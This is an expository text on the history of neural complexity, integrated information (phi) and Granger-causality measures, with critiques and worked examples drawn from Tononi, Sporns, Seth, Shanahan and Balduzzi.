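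Noise also changes which wiring gives the highest phi. When Tononi and Sporns optimised a network with the noise coefficient at 0.1, the result had few connections, whereas at low noise they found dense, varied wiring. This is probably because a unit's total input is limited, and a few strong connections stand out from the noise better than many weak ones.

In another search, Tononi and Sporns fixed the number of connections at 16, each of strength 0.25, and let an evolutionary algorithm rewire them. In the winning network, every unit had two incoming and two outgoing connections, and few pairs of units were connected in both directions. Networks with high C_N, by contrast, tend to have many two-way connections. When each unit has only two outgoing connections, one that returns straight to its source may add little to Φ, because the signal stays within the pair.

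*Measuring information integration* also describes networks that range gradually from modular to uniform. Connection strength falls off around each unit along a bell curve, whose width varies while the total strength stays fixed. When the curve is extremely narrow, each unit connects only to itself and Φ is zero. Φ peaks at an intermediate width and is low again when the connections are nearly uniform. The designers wanted this pattern. C_N does not always follow it, since its Gaussian version keeps rising as the units become more alike.

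### Models of brain wiring

Tononi and Sporns concluded that the thalamocortical system (the thalamus, the cortex and the connections between them) is wired in a way that suits integrating information, and that the cerebellum is not. Tononi supported the comparison with small models of different parts of the brain. In most of them, a varied and well-connected group of eight units represents the thalamocortical system, and other units represent structures attached to it.

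| Model | Complex with the highest Φ | Its Φ | Φ of the larger complex around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum: three modules of eight units | Each module separately | 20 | 5 |
| Thalamocortical group with one brainstem unit that projects to all of it | The group of eight | 61 | 10 |
| The same group with three incoming sensory chains | The group of eight | 61 | 10 |
| The same group with three outgoing motor chains | The group of eight | 61 | 10 |
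| The same group with three loops through other structures | The group of eight | 63 | 10 |

Studies show that patches of the cerebellar cortex become active independently, with little interaction between distant patches. The model reproduces this with many connections within each module and minimal connections between modules. Adding modules would create more complexes without raising the Φ of any of them. Tononi uses this to explain why the cerebellum contributes little to experience.

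The other models concern structures that strongly influence experience but do not seem to be part of what generates it. Damage to the brainstem can cause coma, and signals from the retina usually determine what a person sees. Yet people blinded by retinal damage as adults still have vivid visual dreams. In the model, a sensory chain can strongly affect the thalamocortical group and still lie outside its main complex, because the weakest link of the larger system is between the chain and the group, which can exchange only a little information. The loops stand for circuits that leave the cortex and return to it, such as those through the basal ganglia. They raise the group's Φ slightly, from 61 to 63, by giving its units extra routes to one another, but do not become part of it.

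Tononi also modelled the surgery that disconnects the brain's hemispheres. Two groups of eight units, joined by two-way connections, form a main complex of 16 units with a Φ of 72. When he cuts the connections, each group becomes a complex with a Φ of 61. A single unit that sends input to both groups keeps them together in a larger complex, but one with low Φ. The split into two complexes fits patients in whom each hemisphere appears to have its own experience after surgery. On this measure, each half is about 85% as conscious as the whole was, although it has only half the units.

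In a related model, three modules of four units stand for vision, hearing and areas that serve several senses. Together they form a main complex of 12 units with a Φ of 61. When Tononi inactivates the hearing module, the main complex shrinks to eight units, but Φ falls only to 57. He suggests that the boundary of the main complex might move as attention shifts, with little change in the amount of consciousness.

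These models show that the theory can account for the facts, but they are weak evidence that it is true. Tononi obtained the wiring with a Φ of 74 by optimising for Φ, and judged it similar to the thalamocortical system because both combine specialisation with integration. Nobody had measured Φ for a real thalamocortical system, and a different wiring diagram might have represented it equally well. The cerebellar model is closer to known anatomy, but its result depends on how weak the links between modules are. If Tononi used the same noise level as in the other networks, a single one-way link of strength 0.0015 would produce the published value of 5, and a link of 0.0417 would raise it to about 8.

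Another limitation, which the models share with the eight-unit networks, is that their units are linear, whereas a real neuron's response depends on how close it is to firing. Tononi addresses this separately with the simulations in which sleep makes a network's responses stereotyped even though its connections stay in place. Those simulations support the idea that Φ would fall in dreamless sleep, but he does not report a Φ value for them.

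### The 2004 theory

In Tononi's theory, each complex is a subject of experience, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness it has. Tononi holds that elements outside a complex contribute nothing to its experience, even if they exchange signals with it. The theory is therefore unusually specific about which elements of a network contribute to a given experience.

Tononi illustrates this with a person who sees a blue screen and presses a button. Blue-selective neurons in a high-level colour area should lie inside the main complex. Colour-sensitive cells in the eye, neurons that move the finger and cerebellar neurons that steady the body should lie outside it, although they may be just as active. If the colour area became disconnected from the complex, its neurons could fire as before but contribute nothing to the experience. Silent neurons inside the complex do contribute, because the experience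 rules out states in which they fire. Removing the neurons for red would therefore make the experience of blue less specific. Tononi thought that stimulating and recording many neurons at once could in principle show which belong to the main complex.

Nested complexes are harder to interpret. In Tononi's model, the brainstem unit lies outside the main complex of eight thalamocortical units but belongs to a larger complex of nine units with a Φ of 10. If every complex is a subject, the eight thalamocortical units belong to two subjects at once, one much less conscious than the other. Tononi accepts overlapping complexes and treats the larger one as sharing very little information. Later versions of the theory rule out overlapping complexes.

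Φ measures only the amount of consciousness. Tononi describes its quality, or what an experience is like, by the effective information between every subset of the complex and every other subset. The four-element chain and the network in which one element drives the other three have the same Φ but different sets of these values. In the chain, for instance, noise in elements 1 and 3 affects elements 2 and 4 twice as much as any other combination does. According to the theory, the two systems would have different experiences even if their elements were in the same states. The state at a given moment only determines which of the complex's possible experiences occurs.

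The result also depends on what counts as an element and how long a state lasts. Tononi chooses the scale in space and time at which Φ is highest. In the brain, he expects small columns of cortical neurons that share inputs and outputs to give higher values than single neurons, and whole brain areas to give very low ones. Noise injected into half of the brain would not yet have affected the other half after a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ would be zero. It would grow over roughly 100 milliseconds as the effects spread, and longer intervals would add nothing because the brain settles into states that no longer depend on the disturbance. This agrees fairly well with evidence that a sensory experience takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to form. Under this rule, the programmed units and time steps of an artificial network may not be the right ones to analyse, so the analysis has to search over scales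 as well as subsets.

Because consciousness is a matter of degree in this theory, most natural and artificial systems have some. Even two units that copy each other have a little. Consciousness doesn't require language, a body or a sense of self, although Tononi thinks they help a complex of high Φ to develop. It should be possible to build a conscious artefact by giving it a complex of high Φ, and to design the quality of its experience by arranging the effective information between its parts.

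Tononi expected high phi to be rare outside complex brains, because the necessary conditions are difficult to achieve. His simulations suggest that this may not hold for systems designed to have it. When he rearranged the connections among eight linear units, their phi rose from 20 to 74, slightly more than the 72 of his 16-unit model of two joined hemispheres.

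## 2004 to 2008: causal density and the analysis of simulated and robotic controllers

The eight-unit networks on which Tononi and Sporns calculated Φ had no body and no task. Their method also replaces part of a network's output with noise, which would stop most controllers from working. Anil Seth, then with Gerald Edelman at The Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, California, wanted to analyse networks while they controlled behaviour, without disturbing them. He first used neural complexity (C_N) and then causal density, which also accounts for the direction of influence.

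### A simulated head and eye

Seth and Edelman (2004), in *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, studied a creature made up of a head and an eye. Its network had to keep its gaze on a target that moved around a square plane in front of it, a task called target fixation. The eye could turn within the head, so the head could point at one spot on the plane, H, while the gaze fell on another, G. The plane was 100 units wide and wrapped around, so a point leaving at one edge came back at the opposite one.

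A genetic algorithm produced the controllers. An algorithm of this kind tests a population of networks, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the process over many generations. The score that decided which networks were better was

F = t_fix + 0.25(35 − d̄)

where t_fix is the proportion of time the gaze was on the target and d̄ is the average distance between H and G. The second term rewards a creature for turning its head towards whatever it is looking at. Two random points on this plane are on average about 38 units apart, so a head that moved without regard to the gaze would earn slightly less than nothing from this term, while perfect alignment would earn 8.75. If t_fix ran only from 0 to 1, alignment would matter far more than hitting the target, so the formula makes sense only if t_fix is a percentage.

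The formula does not reward complexity, so any difference in C_N between the evolved controllers had to come from what the task required of them. In this respect the experiment is better evidence than the searches of Tononi and Sporns, who optimised networks for the measure itself.

Seth and Edelman evolved some networks in simple conditions and others in rich ones, varying both the environment and the properties of the head and eye. The networks from the rich conditions behaved more flexibly and robustly and had higher C_N. The size of the difference depended on the body as well as the environment. Seth and Edelman considered the result consistent with high C_N being a common property of adaptive nervous systems.

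A target that moves in a more varied way can raise C_N just by giving the network more varied input, without any special wiring. The environment cannot be the whole explanation, since C_N also varied with the properties of the head and eye. But a different body changes the input too, because the network's movements affect the input it receives. To separate the effects of wiring and input, a researcher has to run the same network in both conditions, or give networks from both conditions the same input.

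### Granger causality

C_N does not measure the direction of influence. If the units that receive visual input vary together with the units that move the eye, C_N increases by the same amount whichever group leads. To find the direction, Seth used a statistical test of causation that the economist Clive Granger had proposed in 1969. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than Y's past alone.

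Seth (2011), in *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, describes the procedure in the manual for a free program that he first released in 2005. To test whether X influences Y in a network where researchers have also recorded other signals, the program does the following:

1. Choose the model order *p*, which is the number of past time steps to use.
2. Predict Y at each moment as a weighted sum of the last *p* values of every signal, including Y itself. Choose the weights that make the errors as small as possible, and note the variance of the errors.
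3. Leave out X, fit the weights again, and note the new error variance.
4. Take the natural logarithm of the second variance divided by the first. This is the strength of the Granger causality from X to Y.
5. Test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose X is random noise with a variance of 1, and each value of Y is 0.447 times the previous value of X plus fresh noise with a variance of 0.8. The error variance in predicting Y is 0.8 when X's past is included and 1.0 when it isn't, because Y's own past doesn't help predict Y. The Granger causality from X to Y is therefore ln(1.0/0.8) = ln(1.25) = 0.22. From Y to X it is zero, because X is fresh, unpredictable noise at every step.

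This value is about as large as those from real recordings. Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, typically found values near 0.2 between neurons in a crab. They also obtained 0.048 for two unrelated artificial signals. Adding a signal nearly always improves the fit a little by chance, so a positive value means little without the significance test in step 5.

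Step 2 uses all the recorded signals because testing them in pairs can produce indirect links. If A influences B and B influences C, the past of A helps to predict C. Once the equation includes B, the past of A no longer improves the prediction, and the link from A to C disappears. *Multivariate Autoregressive Modeling and Granger Causality Analysis of Multiple Spike Trains* illustrates the problem with networks of three simulated neurons, in which a pairwise analysis cannot distinguish direct connections from indirect ones.

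The remedy works only for recorded signals. Suppose the camera pans steadily across a scene, so that each bright edge crosses one photodiode and then the next. The first photodiode's past then predicts the second's signal better than the second's own past does. Granger causality would therefore link photodiodes all over the chip, because their common cause, the scene, is not among the recorded signals. Effective information avoids this error because the researcher supplies the noise. In a simulation, one can avoid hidden causes by recording every unit and every input, but the problem is much more serious in brain recordings.

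The method also assumes that influences are linear, meaning that the effect on Y is a weighted sum. Suppose A and B are independent on-off units, and C is on if exactly one of them was on a moment earlier and off otherwise. A weighted sum of A's and B's past values does not predict C at all, so the program would find no link anywhere in the system.

### From links to causal density

A network of *n* elements has n(n − 1) possible directed links, not counting links from an element to itself. If α of them are significant by Granger causality, then

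causal density = α / (n(n − 1))

Four elements have 12 possible links, so if 3 are significant, the causal density is 3/12 = 0.25. The weighted form sums the strengths of the significant links instead of counting them, then divides by the same n(n − 1).

Seth's manual includes a demonstration with five artificial signals, where signal 1 influences signals 2, 3 and 4, and signals 4 and 5 influence each other. The program tests all 20 possible links and divides the usual significance threshold of 0.01 by 20 to allow for the number of tests. It recovers the five true links, for a causal density of 5/20 = 0.25. The weighted causal density is 0.073, so the five links have an average strength of about 0.29.

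Causal density is zero for independent elements because the past of one doesn't help to predict another. It is also zero for elements in perfect synchrony, because each one's own past already contains everything in the past of the other, so adding the other cannot improve the prediction. Causal density is above zero only when the past of one element helps to predict another element's future better than that element's own past does alone. Barrett and Seth write that a high value indicates that the elements are globally coordinated in their activity. The case of synchrony shows that the elements must also differ from one another.

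This improves on C_N, which keeps rising for continuous signals as they become more alike. Some other results are less intuitive. The values below assume noisy linear units and enough data to detect every real influence.

| Network of four units | Significant links | Causal density |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Always identical | 0 | 0 |
| Chain, 1→2→3→4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two unconnected pairs, each linked both ways | 4 | 0.33 |
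| Ring, 1→2→3→4→1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Every unit linked to every other | 12 | 1 |

The ring and the two unconnected pairs have the same causal density, but only the ring is a single system. Φ distinguishes them because a cut between the pairs severs no connections. Causal density is an average over the whole network and doesn't identify the boundaries of an integrated system, so a researcher has to choose them beforehand. It does fall as unconnected parts are added. Ten unconnected pairs, for example, have a density of 20/380, or about 0.05.

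The last row fits less well with the idea behind these measures. A network in which every unit influences every other in the same way has no specialised parts and a relatively low Φ, yet its causal density is the highest possible. The weighted form helps somewhat, because each link weakens when the units become so similar that they provide little information about one another.

A feedforward network can have a causal density of at most 0.5, because any two of its units can influence each other in only one direction. Like causal density, early Φ did not rule out feedforward networks.

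Barrett and Seth point out that causal density has an advantage over Φ because it covers all the causal interactions, not only those across one chosen division. It therefore needs no normalisation. It also takes far less computation than a full search for complexes, since 24 units have only 552 links to test.

Causal density requires more data as the number of variables grows. With *n* signals and a model order of *p*, predicting each signal takes *np* weights, and the recording must have considerably more time steps than that. A researcher who included all 17,544 neurons of Gamez's network, with only one past value of each, would need well over 17,544 time steps and would have 307,774,392 links to test.

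Causal density also depends on the length of the recording. In the example with X and Y, the link has a strength of 0.22. With 20 time steps left over after fitting the weights, a standard test gives a probability of about 0.04 that chance would produce so large an improvement, so the link fails a threshold of 0.01. With 100 left over, it passes easily. A longer recording of the same network can have a higher causal density because weaker links become significant, so a fair comparison between two networks needs recordings of similar length. The weighted form is less affected because the links that drop out are weak. Some later researchers omit the threshold. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, causal density is the sum of the transfer entropies between two signals in both directions, where transfer entropy is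 the information that one signal's past adds about the other's future.

### Causal links in the evolved controllers

In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (2005), Seth analyzed the head and eye again, this time with Granger causality. He fitted a model with 32 signals and four past time steps, so the prediction of each signal used 128 past values. On average, the model accounted for about 90% of the variance. This suggests that linear equations approximated these networks reasonably well. However, a smooth signal is easy to predict from its own past, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that the links the model finds between signals are right.

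Networks that supported rich adaptive behaviour had higher causal density than those that supported simpler behaviour. Causal density and C_N thus ranked the same controllers as more complex. The two measures could have given different results, because C_N measures the dependence between units at the same moment, whereas causal density measures the influence of the past on the present.

The analysis also gives the causal flow of each unit, which C_N cannot. Seth defined causal flow as the number of links going out from a unit minus the number coming in. Units with a strongly positive flow are causal sources, and those with a strongly negative flow are causal sinks. In the demonstration with five signals, signal 1 is a source with a flow of +3. The controllers for rich behaviour had a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs than the simpler controllers, and a different arrangement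 of sources and sinks.

The stronger flow could mean that these networks relied more on their inputs. A controller for an undemanding task might do well with a fixed routine that its inputs barely affect, so past inputs would help little in predicting its outputs. That would also explain part of the difference in causal density without integration in Tononi's sense, since a pure relay from sensors to muscles has causal links too.

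Seth then lesioned the networks, removing parts of them, and found that the causal analysis predicted the functional consequences. This test is important because a lesion is a physical intervention, while the Granger links come from passive observation of the intact network. In these controllers, at least, the statistical links reflected influences that mattered for the network's function. It helped that the linear model fit well and that every unit could be recorded, which avoided the problem of hidden causes inside the network. The test cannot show that causal density is related to experience, and Seth presented the work as a method for studying neural dynamics.

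### Darwin X

*Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device* (Krichmar, Seth and colleagues, 2005) applied the same kind of analysis to Darwin X, a physical robot that moved around in a real environment, rather than to a simulated head and eye. A simulated nervous system controlled the robot and included a detailed model of the hippocampus, which mammals need for spatial memory, and of the surrounding cortex. The robot had to learn the way to a particular place from the cues around it.

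As the robot explored, some units in its simulated hippocampus began to respond in particular places, much like the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. The network developed these responses by associating cues from the robot's senses. Darwin X had a great advantage over a rat because the researchers could record every unit during behaviour and knew every connection.

Signals from the neighbouring cortex can reach the output region of the hippocampus directly, through the perforant path, or through several hippocampal regions in turn, along the trisynaptic loop. Krichmar and colleagues used Granger causality to find which route influenced the place units while the robot was doing the task, and found that the causal pathways shifted as it learned. The wiring diagram alone could not have shown this shift, because both routes are always present in the anatomy. The results led to predictions about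 the roles of the two routes in real animals.

In *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations* (2007), Seth and Edelman moved from analyzing whole regions to analyzing single units. They started with a specific output of the nervous system and considered the network activity that led to it. From this large set of interactions between units, they used Granger causality to pick out those that were causally significant for the output. They called these interactions a causal core.

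The causal cores were small compared with the sets of interactions that contained them, and they shrank as the robot learned. Seth and Edelman suggested that learning selects specific causal pathways from a large and varied repertoire. Edelman had long argued for a theory of this kind, in which the brain first produces many different neural circuits and experience then strengthens the useful ones.

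Shorter recordings could also explain why the causal cores shrank. The recordings ranged from 450 to 4,994 time steps, and fewer links reach significance in a short recording. If the robot found its goal faster with practice, its later trials would be shorter, and the causal cores would shrink even if the network had not changed. Seth and Edelman split each recording in two and repeated the analysis, with qualitatively identical results. This makes the explanation less likely, but halving the recordings is a mild test when the longest is 11 times as long as the shortest.

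Learning also makes Granger causality difficult to apply, because the method requires each signal to be stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay the same over time, and a nervous system that is learning changes by definition. Seth's manual recommends dividing a recording into short windows if there is enough data, since each window may be stationary even if the whole recording is not. The program checks for stationarity with two standard tests, which can disagree. On its own demonstration data, one test gives a warning about signal 1 and the other finds no problem.

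Both Darwin X studies used Granger causality to find particular links and pathways, without summarising them as a causal density for the whole nervous system. A causal core can shrink while causal density stays high, because the core contains only the links behind one output. If different outputs came to depend on different small cores, the network as a whole could have as many significant links as before. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a network becomes causally denser as it gets better at something. The head-and-eye controllers with richer behaviour had more causal interactions, but as the robot learned places, the number of interactions behind each output fell.

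### Clusters of spiking neurons

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, used causal density itself in his 2008 paper *Dynamical Complexity in Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*. Tononi and Sporns had studied networks of linear units, but Shanahan, like Gamez, simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses. He wanted to test whether small-world wiring makes a network's dynamics more complex. In a small-world network most connections are local, but a few long ones keep the path between any two units short. The wiring of the cortex is often described this way.

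He started with separate clusters of neurons, with many connections inside each cluster and none between them. He then redirected each connection to another cluster with a certain probability. If the probability is zero, the clusters cannot influence one another. If it is high, the connections are spread evenly across the network and the clusters disappear. Intermediate probabilities produce small-world networks.

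Shanahan chose causal density because it uses earlier observations. A pulse takes time to travel and have an effect, so the evidence that one cluster influences another is spread out over time. In the example of X and Y, each value of Y depends on the previous value of X, but their simultaneous values are unrelated. Mutual information and C_N are therefore both zero when computed only from simultaneous values, but the Granger causality from X to Y is 0.22.

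The results broadly supported the hypothesis, but only within a narrow range of parameters, so small-world wiring alone is not enough to give a network like this one a high causal density. The result resembles the peaks in Φ and, under some conditions, in C_N that other researchers found at an intermediate spread of connections.

Within the narrow range, causal density appeared to be lower when the activity was more synchronous, meaning that rhythms stayed in phase. This follows partly from the definition of causal density, because as clusters synchronize, each one's past becomes a better substitute for the past of the others, and fewer links pass the test. The finding is therefore not independent evidence that synchrony reduces complexity, but it does show that the measure behaves as intended in a network of spiking neurons, where nobody could have worked out the answer by hand.

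Granger causality is difficult to apply to spikes because its linear equations are designed for a signal that varies continuously, and a spike train is zero almost everywhere, with an occasional jump. The easy solution is to smooth the spikes, for instance by replacing each one with half of a bell curve that starts at the spike and fades away. (A whole bell curve would begin before the spike, so an effect could seem to come before its cause.) However, the width chosen for smoothing can affect the result. *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models* avoids smoothing by using a different statistical model, which predicts the probability that a neuron fires based on its own past spikes and those of the other neurons. It tests this model on a simulated network of nine neurons with both excitatory and inhibitory connections.

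### A link without a synapse

The lesion checks on the head and eye suggested that Granger links correspond to real influences. Kispersky and colleagues ran a stricter test on an animal. A cluster of 26 neurons controls stomach movements in the crab *Cancer borealis*, and physiologists have mapped the connections in the part that produces a steady rhythm. Three types of neuron fire there in a repeating cycle, first PD, then LP, then PY. All the chemical synapses are inhibitory, and PY has no synapse onto PD.

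The analysis found the same three links in recordings from each of four crabs: from PD to LP, from LP to PY, and from PY to PD. This is half of the six possible links, or a causal density of 0.5. The first two links correspond to synapses, but the one from PY to PD does not. Kispersky and colleagues had used only the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, about 40% of a cycle, which they considered too short for an indirect influence through LP to explain the link.

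They attributed it to the real circuit's strong, regular rhythm. PY always fires shortly before PD, so activity in PY predicts activity in PD well, whether or not it causes it. Tests on artificial data without such a rhythm supported this explanation. When one noise signal followed another after 200 milliseconds, the analysis found the right direction for both positive and negative correlations. It also recovered the wiring of three simulated neurons that fired irregularly and inhibited one another in a circle.

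A longer window would not have solved the problem, because once the window covers a whole cycle of a regular rhythm, each neuron's own past predicts its future almost perfectly and no other neuron can improve the prediction. Real influences would then disappear from the analysis. Two researchers could get quite different causal densities for the same rhythmic network by choosing different window lengths, or model orders. Seth's manual advises checking that results stay similar when the order changes.

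Kispersky and colleagues also varied the strength of synapses in models of the circuit and found no direct relationship with the strength of Granger causality. They explain that the method combines the effect of a synapse with the properties of the receiving neuron. A strong synapse onto a neuron that fires rhythmically on its own may hardly improve the prediction of that neuron's activity, whereas a weak synapse onto a neuron near its threshold may improve it a lot. A high value of weighted causal density therefore does not show that connections are strong. In a network with a strong rhythm, even the unweighted count may reflect the order in which neurons fire more than their influence on one another.

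## 2006 to 2008: objections to phi and its revision

Tononi's theory treats Φ as the amount of consciousness in a complex, so a trivial system with a very high Φ is a serious problem for it. Seth and colleagues described two such systems in *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006): a network whose Φ grows without limit as it gets larger, and a pair of oscillators whose Φ is infinite.

### A network with only two resting states

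The network is a simple Hopfield network, a type named after John Hopfield, in which every unit connects to every other and the activity settles into one of a few stable patterns. In this one, unit j adds 2ʲ to the input of every unit, including itself, when its own value is zero or above, and subtracts 2ʲ when its value is negative. The value of unit i at the next step is therefore

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ 2ʲ f(xⱼ(t)), for j = 1 to n

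where f is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of xⱼ. With three units, the strengths are 2, 4 and 8. Since 8 outweighs 2 + 4, every unit takes the sign of unit 3 after one step. After two steps they all stand at +14 or all at −14, and they stay there. A larger network does the same thing, with its last unit choosing between two resting states.

Its Φ is nevertheless n bits. Suppose random signs replace the outputs of units 1 and 2. Unit 3 keeps its own sign, say plus, so it receives 8 ± 4 ± 2, which is 14, 10, 6 or 2 with equal probability, giving 2 bits of effective information. Noise in unit 3 reaches units 1 and 2 as +8 or −8, giving 1 bit. Their inputs also contain a trace of the noise from the step before, but it cancels out of the calculation. The total for this division is 3 bits, as it is for the other two.

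The argument works at any size because changing the signs in a set of distinct powers of two always changes their sum. If k of the n units become noise sources, the other n − k units receive k bits. If those n − k units become the noise sources instead, they send n − k bits back. The total is therefore n bits for every division of the network. Smaller subsets have a lower Φ, so the whole network is the main complex. A network of 100 units would have a Φ of 100 bits, but neural complexity and causal density calculated from a recording of the settled network would both be zero, because its activity no longer changes.

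A hundred units would also need connection strengths up to 2¹⁰⁰, and each unit would have to detect the weakest signal even when the strongest was present. Any realistic amount of noise would mask most of the signals. The example is therefore an idealisation, but so were the eight-unit networks of Tononi and Sporns, whose high values depended on almost noiseless units.

Seth and colleagues then described the same network by its outputs, +1 or −1, instead of its total inputs. The network behaves identically, but each receiving unit now has only two possible states, and they all respond alike. At most 1 bit can cross a division in each direction, so Φ cannot exceed 2 bits, however large the network is. (For this network Φ is 1 bit, because only noise in the last unit makes any difference.) Tononi's rule is to choose the description with the highest Φ, which here is the one based on total inputs,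 where Φ has no upper limit. Seth and colleagues concluded that nobody could apply the rule in practice.

They also found that the definition did not specify whether to compare the noise in A with the state of B at the same instant or after the signal has had time to reach B. With the first comparison, Φ is zero for every system that runs in discrete time steps, so they used the second.

### Two oscillators

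Each of the two oscillators has a phase, its position in a repeating cycle of length T. They are coupled so strongly that they always run in step, so any change in the phase of one is fully reproduced in the other. The effective information in each direction is therefore the entropy of the phase. Since two elements have only one bipartition, Φ is twice that entropy.

The entropy depends on how finely one divides the cycle. With m equal intervals it is log₂ m, so two intervals give a Φ of 2 bits, 1,024 intervals give 20 bits, and an infinitely fine division gives infinity. Differential entropy is finite, but here it is log₂ T, which depends on the unit of time. For a cycle that lasts one second:

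| Unit of time | T | log₂ T | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1/60 | −5.9 | −11.8 bits |
| Seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Milliseconds | 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9 bits |

A negative amount of consciousness makes no sense. The search for the weakest link also fails, because it would require dividing by zero or a negative number.

Part of the oscillator argument depends on perfect coupling. With a little noise, the pair's Φ is finite and does not depend on the unit of time. For example, if knowing one oscillator's phase leaves the other's uncertain over 1% of the cycle, the mutual information is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and Φ is 13.3 bits. In a larger system, however, the normalisation still uses the maximum entropy of a continuous variable, so the choice of units could change which division counts as the weakest. Φ also still rises as the coupling becomes more precise. Narrowing the uncertainty to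 a ten-thousandth of the cycle would raise Φ to 26.6 bits, and it is hard to believe that this would make the two oscillators more conscious.

### The formula and the theory

Sleep poses a different problem. Because Φ measures capacity, a Φ calculated from the wiring does not change when a person falls into dreamless sleep unless the wiring changes. Tononi pointed out that sleep changes how neurons respond. That would resolve the problem for a Φ measured by disturbing a real brain, but not for one calculated on the linear models he and Sporns used.

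How serious these objections are depends on what Φ is for. A better formula could fix the normalisation problem and the gap about timing. Dependence on the choice of variables is only an inconvenience if Φ is a scientific instrument and researchers make the same choice for every system they compare. But if Φ *is* consciousness, an observer's choice of description must not change it. Seth and colleagues accepted that neural complexity and causal density also depend on the choice of variables, but nobody had proposed either as a fundamental quantity that corresponds to the amount of subjective experience.

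The Hopfield network also counts against the identity, but only for someone who is sure that the network is not conscious, and a committed defender could accept that it is. The example still weakens the case for Φ as a formula, because Tononi wanted high values to go with a large repertoire and this network uses only two states. The capacity objection is the strongest objection to the identity, because a quantity that stayed constant while consciousness came and went could be a precondition of consciousness but not consciousness itself. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues later tried to separate the useful part of the theory from the contested part by distinguishing two versions of it.

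Seth and colleagues offered guidelines for new measures to be used in combination, rather than a single replacement for Φ. They held that the neural systems behind consciousness have spatial, temporal and recursive complexity, the last referring to a hierarchy of levels. A measure might capture one of these and miss the others. Neural complexity, for instance, compares groups of different sizes but ignores the order of events, which causal density captures. They also expected a satisfactory theory to have a qualitative part. Their approach leaves open how to rank two systems when the measures disagree.

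### From Φ to φ

Balduzzi and Tononi published a new measure, φ, in 2008. The revision deals with several objections from the 2006 paper, which their main text does not cite. The new measure applies to networks of discrete units that update together in time steps, and it gives a separate value for each state a network enters. The state consists only of the units' outputs. They reason that a unit's internal condition is irrelevant because the unit can affect the others only through its output.

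The calculation works backwards from the network's current state to its possible causes. Before the mechanisms are taken into account, all 2ⁿ possible previous states of n on-off units are equally likely. This distribution is the prior repertoire. The posterior repertoire includes only the previous states that could have led to the current one through the network's mechanisms, weighted by how likely each was to produce it.

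Effective information now means the distance between the two repertoires, measured by relative entropy:

ei = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)]

where p(s) is the posterior probability of a previous state s, and q(s) is its prior probability. Because the prior is uniform, this equals n minus the entropy of the posterior. It is zero if the current state reveals nothing about its cause, as when every unit fires regardless of its input or fires purely at random.

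To find φ, one divides the network into parts and calculates a posterior repertoire for each, replacing the signals from other parts with noise. The relative entropy between the whole network's repertoire and the product of the parts' repertoires is the information that the whole adds. φ is this relative entropy at the minimum information partition, the division for which its normalised value is lowest.

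This search allows any number of parts, unlike the 2004 search. For m parts, the normalisation divides by m − 1 times the maximum entropy of the smallest part. The search also includes the undivided network, for which the comparison is with the uniform prior and the divisor is n.

### Three AND gates

One example is a network of three units, each an AND gate that fires if both of the others fired at the previous step. The state 110 (units 1 and 2 on, unit 3 off) leads to 001. Similarly, 101 leads to 010 and 011 leads to 100. The state 111 leads to itself, and every other state leads to 000.

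| State entered | Possible causes | Effective information | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 001 | 110 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 111 | 111 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The state 001 has one possible cause out of eight, so it generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of effective information. The state 000 has four possible causes, so it generates log₂ (8/4) = 1 bit.

One way to divide the network when calculating φ for the state 001 is to cut unit 2 off from units 1 and 3. Unit 3 is on, so unit 1 must have been on before. Unit 1 is off, so unit 3 is twice as likely to have been off before as on. Unit 2 sends no signal to itself, so its state gives no information about its own past. Together, the parts assign a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to the true cause, 110. The whole network assigns it a probability of 1 and so adds log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Cutting off unit 1 gives the same result,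 and cutting off unit 3 gives 4.17 bits.

The smaller part in each of these divisions has a maximum entropy of 1 bit, so normalisation leaves their values unchanged, and the lowest among them is 1.58. Dividing the network into three single units gives 3 bits, which is divided by 2 to give 1.5. The undivided network gives 3/3 = 1, lower still, so φ is the full 3 bits.

In the state 111, the states of units 1 and 2 are enough to show that both were on before, without unit 3. Only the previous state of unit 3 remains undetermined when the parts are taken separately, so the whole adds 1 bit. After normalisation, this division has a value of 1, the same as the undivided network. The rules break ties by taking the lower value before normalisation, so φ is 1 bit even though only one previous state could have produced 111.

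Including the undivided network in the search changes these results substantially. If the search covered only divisions into two parts, φ would be 1.58 bits for 001 and 0.67 bits for 000. Balduzzi and Tononi restricted the search this way for most of their examples to save computation, and showed that this gives a lower bound on the expected value of φ. But some of their published values come from the undivided network, so not all of them are comparable.

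### Quiet, busy and replayed networks

Larger networks showed the same pattern as the three AND gates, with φ highest when some units were on and others off. Balduzzi and Tononi tested four networks in which a unit fires if it receives two or more spikes. φ was low when no units fired, because a silent unit of this kind gives little information about its inputs. It was zero when all of them fired, because the parts then account for all the information in the whole. φ peaked between these extremes, at a higher firing rate in networks with more connections.

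They compared the silent networks to deep anaesthesia and some comas, and the hyperactive ones to generalised seizures. For early sleep, they changed the rules so that activity repeatedly built up and shut down. φ peaked when a few units were firing and fell nearly to zero at both extremes. This reasonably resembles slow-wave sleep, in which cortical neurons alternate between activity and silence about once a second, but a network of eight units can't show much more than a resemblance.

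Another experiment compared interaction with replay, using four units that step through all 16 of their states in binary counting order, from 0000 to 1111, and then start again. In one version the units produce the sequence by interacting. In the other, each unit runs through its own list of outputs and ignores the other units. Recordings of the two versions would be identical, so no calculation on the recordings could tell them apart. φ is zero in every state of the replay, but 4 bits or 0.19 bits in the interacting version, depending on the state.

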